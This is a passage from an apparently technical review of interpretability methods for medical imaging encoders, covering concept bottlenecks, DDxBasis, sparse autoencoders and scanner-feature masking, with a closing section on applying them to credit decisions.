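The concept scores matched the radiologists' ratings poorly. Tushar and colleagues measured the match on nodules held out from training, using R², the share of the variation in ratings that the scores explain. With FMCIB, R² was 0.24 for subtlety, 0.17 for both spiculation and texture, and 0.15 for lobulation. With CT-FM, R² for the same four concepts ranged from 0.05 to 0.11. For calcification, sphericity and internal structure, R² was near zero with both encoders.

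An R² of 0.24 means that the typical error is √(1 − 0.24) = 0.87 times what it would be if the model gave every nodule the average rating. For spiculation with CT-FM, R² was 0.08, so the factor is 0.96. Some of the error may come from disagreement among radiologists rather than the encoders, but a doctor who sees such a score labelled "spiculation" would probably trust it too much. Reporting only FMCIB's R² on the training nodules would make the concepts look almost perfect. It was 0.98, as expected from a regression with more inputs (4,096) than examples (2,610).

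| Inputs to the malignancy model | Includes nodule size? | External AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Size alone | Yes | 0.73 |
| CT-FM concepts and size | Yes | 0.72 |
| FMCIB concepts and size | Yes | 0.73 |
| CT-FM embedding | No | 0.60 |
| FMCIB embedding | No | 0.67 |

The concept models seem to beat the embeddings by 0.12 and 0.06, but only the concept models received the nodule's size. Size alone does as well as the concept models, so it could account for the whole gain. Tushar and colleagues leave testing the embeddings with size to future work, and they report no model that used the concepts without size. On held-out nodules from the screening trial, the concept models and size alone all had an AUROC of 0.86, so the concepts added nothing measurable there either.

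The additive model lets a user see what each input contributed. Tushar and colleagues raised each concept score from its 10th to its 90th percentile while keeping the other inputs fixed. With FMCIB, the predicted risk rose by an average of 0.07 for lobulation, 0.05 for subtlety and 0.03 for spiculation. The lobulation figure describes how f responds to the lobulation score, which explains only 15% of the variation in radiologists' ratings of lobulation, so it is weak evidence about how the model responds to lobed nodules.

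By Rudin's rule, a hospital with these results should measure the nodule and leave the encoder out. For concept bottlenecks, the study shows only that replacing the embedding with a named score doesn't reduce accuracy when another input already provides most of the predictive power. The method still needs testing on a task where the embedding itself predicts well.

### Learning the concepts first and naming them later

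Radiologists' ratings are expensive, and an encoder may not represent the attributes they rate. Huang, McKay and Durr (2026), in *DDxBasis*, therefore let the model find its own concepts while it learns to classify images. They used DINOv3, an encoder pretrained on photographs, and kept it frozen. Their model takes the output of all 12 layers of the encoder, and learns 12 concepts per layer, 144 in total. The score for a diagnosis k is

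score_k = Σ presence_u × weight_uk + constant_k

where presence_u, between 0 and 1, is the degree to which the image shows concept u, and no weight is negative. Nobody can compare 144 contributions at a glance, so Huang and colleagues group the concepts into four to six axes, each of which contrasts two groups of diagnoses. The grouping divides up every concept's contribution without a remainder, so the contributions of the axes still add up exactly to the score. One to three axes usually account for most of a decision.

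DDxBasis outperformed a linear head on the same encoder's last layer in all five medical tasks. On skin lesions, its balanced accuracy was 86.1% against 71.1%, and on chest X-rays its AUROC was 0.813 against 0.752. Part of the gain comes from using more of the encoder's layers, since combining linear heads from all 12 layers reached a balanced accuracy of 76.8% on skin lesions. Specialised chest X-ray models still did better than DDxBasis, with AUROCs of 0.823 to 0.844.

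Tushar and colleagues knew what the concepts in their CT study were supposed to mean, but the scores matched those concepts poorly. The explanation in DDxBasis accounts for the whole score, but researchers have to infer what each axis means. Vision-language models suggest names for the axes by comparing images with a fixed list of clinical terms. For skin lesions, Huang and colleagues could check five of the names against structures that dermatologists had marked, such as pigment networks, and four agreed. They acknowledge that no blinded clinicians have checked the names and that an axis need not correspond to one clinical variable.

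An explanation can be misleading even when its terms sum exactly to the model's score. Prototype models, which score an image by how much its parts resemble learned examples, also produce an exact sum. But *Tell me why* (Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that these models often highlight the wrong parts of an image and that one prototype can stand for different things in different images.

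The best evidence for DDxBasis is a test with a shortcut that Huang and colleagues planted. They drew a green dot on 90% of the melanomas in the training images and on 5% of the other lesions. When they moved the dots to other lesions in the test images, the model's accuracy fell by 25 points. One side of a single axis carried 83% of the dot's evidence for melanoma, and the naming step labelled it "a green dot". Removing that axis raised accuracy on these test images from 58.1% to 78.0%, recovering most of the loss.

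When the dot was less strongly linked to melanoma, removal recovered 5.2 of the 11.5 points lost. The naming step worked only because "a green dot" was among its candidate terms, and a developer who doesn't suspect a shortcut won't list it. Huang and colleagues partly address this by also comparing each axis with recorded facts about how the images were made. On chest X-rays, this pointed to an axis that tracks whether the beam passed through the patient from the front or the back. The model's AUROC was 0.88 when the diagnosis was the one usually seen with that view and 0.66 when it wasn't. Huang and colleagues did not fix this shortcut.

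### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder can be added to an embedding without any diagnoses or concept labels. It is a small network that rewrites the embedding z as a longer list h and then tries to reconstruct z from that list:

h = ReLU(W_e(z − b_d) + b_e)

ẑ = W_d·h + b_d

loss = ‖ẑ − z‖² + λ·Σ hᵢ

The first line is the sparse autoencoder's encoder, which is separate from the foundation model's frozen encoder. W_e and W_d are matrices, b_e and b_d are lists of constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The second line is the decoder, which adds up one fixed direction for each active feature. The loss penalises reconstruction errors. It also penalises the total activity of the features, weighted by λ, so that most features are zero for any one input.

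Suppose a toy embedding has two numbers and the decoder has three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The network can rebuild the embedding (0.6, 0.8) with activities of 0.6 and 0.8 on the first two directions, for a penalty of 1.4λ, or with an activity of 1 on the third, for a penalty of λ. The penalty therefore favours the single feature. If the third direction stands for something that often occurs in the data, such as fluid in the lungs, the network may learn a separate feature for it. An ordinary embedding has too few numbers to represent every concept separately.

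The decoder also allows a user to take apart the score of an existing linear head. Substituting the reconstruction into w·z gives

w·z = Σ hᵢ(w·dᵢ) + w·b_d + w·(z − ẑ)

where dᵢ is the decoder direction of feature i. Each feature contributes its activity times w·dᵢ. The last term is the part of the score that the features don't explain. Even when the reconstruction is good overall, this term can be large if the errors happen to lie in the direction the head uses. Training a new head on h avoids the problem, but the result is a different predictor.

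### What a few features preserve

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) at Stanford trained sparse autoencoders on embeddings of 909,873 CT and MRI slices from 1,844 scans. The embeddings came from BiomedParse, a medical encoder, and from DINOv3. Their autoencoders keep a set number of features active on average, instead of using the penalty described above.

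Their main result is that ten features recover up to 87.8% of the full embedding's performance. This figure is a ratio of AUROCs, which makes the features look better than they are because guessing already scores 0.5. BiomedParse's full embedding had an AUROC of 0.907, so ten features reached about 0.80, and guessing would recover 55% by the same measure. As a share of the gain over guessing, ten features recovered about 73% for BiomedParse and 61% for DINOv3. That is still a lot for ten numbers in place of more than a thousand, but the tasks were to recognise normal anatomy in images that exclude disease, so the study doesn't show how well ten features would identify a tumour.

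A sparse autoencoder will find features in any set of numbers, including the output of a network that has learned nothing. As a control, Wesp and colleagues also trained sparse autoencoders on a copy of BiomedParse with random weights. Their reconstructions explained up to 91.5% of the variation, compared with up to 94.1% for the trained encoder. A good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that the features mean anything.

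On the anatomy tasks, the features from the untrained network reached AUROCs of only 0.61 to 0.65. On a measure of whether each feature responds to one particular set of organs, they scored 0.04 to 0.20, compared with 0.36 to 0.71 for DINOv3's features and 0.04 to 0.39 for BiomedParse's. Some of BiomedParse's autoencoders therefore did no better on this measure than those for the untrained network. Training the network clearly improved the features, but a user has to check for this improvement in each autoencoder.

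### Sparse features against plain probes

If sparse features correspond to real concepts, a classifier built on them should need fewer examples and cope better with unusual data. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on embeddings from language models. They assembled 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline had appeared on a front page, and compared classifiers built on sparse features with five ordinary methods, including logistic regression and boosted trees.

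They asked whether adding the sparse methods to a set of ordinary ones would help. For each task, they picked the method with the best validation result and then measured it on test data. With plentiful data, they picked a sparse classifier for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance fell slightly. Sparse features brought no meaningful improvement when examples were few, when one answer was rare or when some labels were wrong. On eight tasks whose test data differed from the training data, for instance in language, sparse features often did worse than logistic regression.

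Naming the features did help to find some of the problems. A classifier for mentions of living rooms used eight features, including one that a language model had described as relating to scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant feature raised the AUROC on the altered test data by 0.024. But Kantamneni and colleagues could get most such insights, including which data was mislabelled, with ordinary methods.

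Medical images may behave differently from text, but the Stanford results are similar. Even with all their features, the best sparse autoencoders kept only 90% to 93% of the full embedding's AUROC. That loss might be acceptable if doctors can understand the features, so the quality of the names matters.

### From a name to a reason

Named features need two separate tests, one for whether the name is accurate and one for whether the feature plays any part in the prediction, because a feature can pass the first and fail the second.

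Names usually come from a language model that is given the images on which a feature is most active. Wesp and colleagues had MedGemma, a medical model from Google, describe the 100 features from DINOv3 and the 100 from BiomedParse that scored best for responding to one thing. In a separate run, MedGemma picked the right description out of five for 83 of the DINOv3 features and 70 of the BiomedParse features, where guessing would give 20 for each. But both runs used the same images, so this doesn't test whether the descriptions fit new ones. Wesp and colleagues also left the untrained network out of this test, and some of its features might have received passable names too.

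*MEDSAE* (Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter test on chest X-rays. MedGemma was given a feature's name and a set of images, half of which activated the feature, and had to pick out that half. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. MedGemma exceeded 70% for 21 sparse features, compared with two of the numbers in the original embedding, and its best result was 82%. The autoencoder had 16 times as many features as the embedding had numbers, but sparse features more often had high accuracy even allowing for this.

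A named feature can combine a disease with medical equipment. One feature, with an accuracy of 73%, is called "severe right-sided pneumothorax with significant subcutaneous emphysema and multiple lines/tubes in place". Pneumothorax is a collapsed lung, so a head that uses this feature could be responding to the disease or to the tubes, which is the confusion that Zech and colleagues warned about. Even an accurate name doesn't show which of them matters to the prediction.

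To find out whether a prediction depends on a feature, a researcher has to change the feature and rerun the model. In *PSF-Med*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) did this with a version of MedGemma that sometimes changed its yes-or-no answer about an X-ray when they reworded the question. They collected 158 such cases and removed the contribution of a single sparse feature that seemed to track the wording. On average, this undid 45% of the shift between yes and no, and it restored the original answer in 15% of the cases. The feature affected the answers, but so did other parts of the model. MedGemma generates text, but the same test is simpler for a prediction head that takes sparse features as input, because removing a feature means setting one number to zero.

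Checking each feature's name and the predictor's dependence on it is impractical when there are thousands of features. In *ANYBOTTLE*, Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026) therefore choose a small set before naming any. They train an ordinary head on the frozen encoder, then select sparse features one at a time, each time adding the feature that best explains the part of the head's output not yet explained by those already chosen. This leaves a few dozen features for a person to review. Stammer and colleagues warn that the predictor may still rely on a well-named concept for the wrong reason. A reviewer who knows the field has a better chance of noticing this in a short list.

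### Masking the scanner

Sparse features can be useful without names if a researcher can identify the harmful ones in another way. *EXPOSE* (Witte, Lennartz and colleagues, 2026) used such features to remove traces of the scanner before predicting whether prostate cancer would return within five years of surgery. It started from H0-mini, the distilled pathology encoder, and converted its 768-number embedding into 3,840 sparse features.

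To find the scanner features, they used 8,141 tissue samples that two scanners had each digitised. They trained a linear classifier to tell the scanners apart and ranked the sparse features by their weight in it. Then they set the top k features to zero and trained a relapse head on the remaining features, using images from scanner A only. They tested the head on new patients' images from both scanners and on four sets with changes that were absent from the training data: tissue from another part of the prostate, thinner slices, thicker slices, and much longer staining.

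| Test images | Original embedding | Sparse, none masked | Sparse, 256 masked | Sparse, 3,500 masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner A | 0.682 | 0.692 | 0.694 | 0.692 |
| Scanner B | 0.686 | 0.694 | 0.698 | 0.691 |
| Other part of the prostate | 0.654 | 0.655 | 0.658 | 0.677 |
| Thin slices | 0.605 | 0.578 | 0.578 | 0.586 |
| Thick slices | 0.582 | 0.584 | 0.584 | 0.596 |
| Long staining | 0.617 | 0.618 | 0.620 | 0.627 |
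| Mean of the four new conditions | 0.614 | 0.609 | 0.610 | 0.622 |

On the two familiar scanners, masking 256 features gave the best result, with an average AUROC 0.012 above the original embedding's. Switching to sparse features accounted for 0.009 of that gain, before any masking. Under the four new conditions, the same setting did slightly worse than the original embedding. Only masking 3,500 of the 3,840 features raised the average there, by less than 0.01, and predictions for thin slices were still worse than without the autoencoder.

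A hospital would have trouble choosing how many features to mask. Masking 256 worked best on the validation images from the two familiar scanners, and 3,500 was best only on the test sets with new conditions. A hospital without images from new conditions would probably choose 256 and lose a little performance when conditions changed.

The pattern of gains is also odd for a method that removes scanner traces. The largest gain, 0.024, was for tissue from another part of the prostate, which had the same scanner, slice thickness and staining time as the training images. Perhaps a head with only 340 features left is less likely to overfit the training data. Masking 3,500 random features and retraining the relapse head would test this, but Witte and colleagues used random masking only as a control for a separate measure, a variant of the Robustness Index. The choice of features did matter, which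 supports their explanation. On validation images from scanner A, masking 3,500 features by the ranking they adopted gave an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.697 and 0.688 for two other rankings.

These gains are much smaller than the improvement Filiot and colleagues reported from fine-tuning pathology encoders, though the two studies measured different things. H0-mini starts with a comparatively weak hospital signature, so masking might help more with an encoder such as Phikon-v2. All the images came from one in-house collection, and nobody has yet shown that features identified with one pair of scanners are the right ones to mask at another hospital.

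### Named features for payment histories

None of these studies used payment histories. Stammer and colleagues tested their method on images, news articles and medical abstracts, and say that applying it to a new kind of data only requires a different encoder and set of features. A lender could therefore try it on an encoder like PRAGMA, but would face some problems that a hospital doesn't.

Labels for a concept bottleneck would be easier to get in lending than in radiology. A computer can count the overdrafts in a payment history, while someone has to pay radiologists to rate spiculation. But if a computer can calculate a concept directly, there is much less reason to use a bottleneck. If an applicant had five overdrafts, a lender gains nothing by having g estimate 3.4 from the embedding, and a refusal notice based on that estimate could be wrong. The lender would do better to give the head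 the actual count, as in an ordinary credit model. A bottleneck makes more sense for concepts that are hard to write as a formula, such as whether an experienced loan officer would judge someone's income to be stable. The lender would then need loan officers to rate thousands of histories, and would have to test the scores for leakage.

A sparse autoencoder might find patterns in payments that no analyst had thought to define. Suppose one feature is most active for customers with many betting payments, and a language model names it "frequent gambling". The lender computes risk scores with a head on the sparse features, and this feature raises the score most for 1,000 refused applicants. If 300 of them have never made a betting payment, their refusal notices would give a false reason, even though the arithmetic behind the score is exact. Unlike a radiologist with an X-ray, the lender can check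 every case automatically by counting the betting payments in the applicant's history before sending the letter.

The count would reveal a wrong name but wouldn't show that betting caused the refusal. The feature might respond to late-night card payments in general, which some applicants with betting payments also make. To find out, the lender would have to delete the betting payments and rerun the pipeline, as it would to check an attribution.
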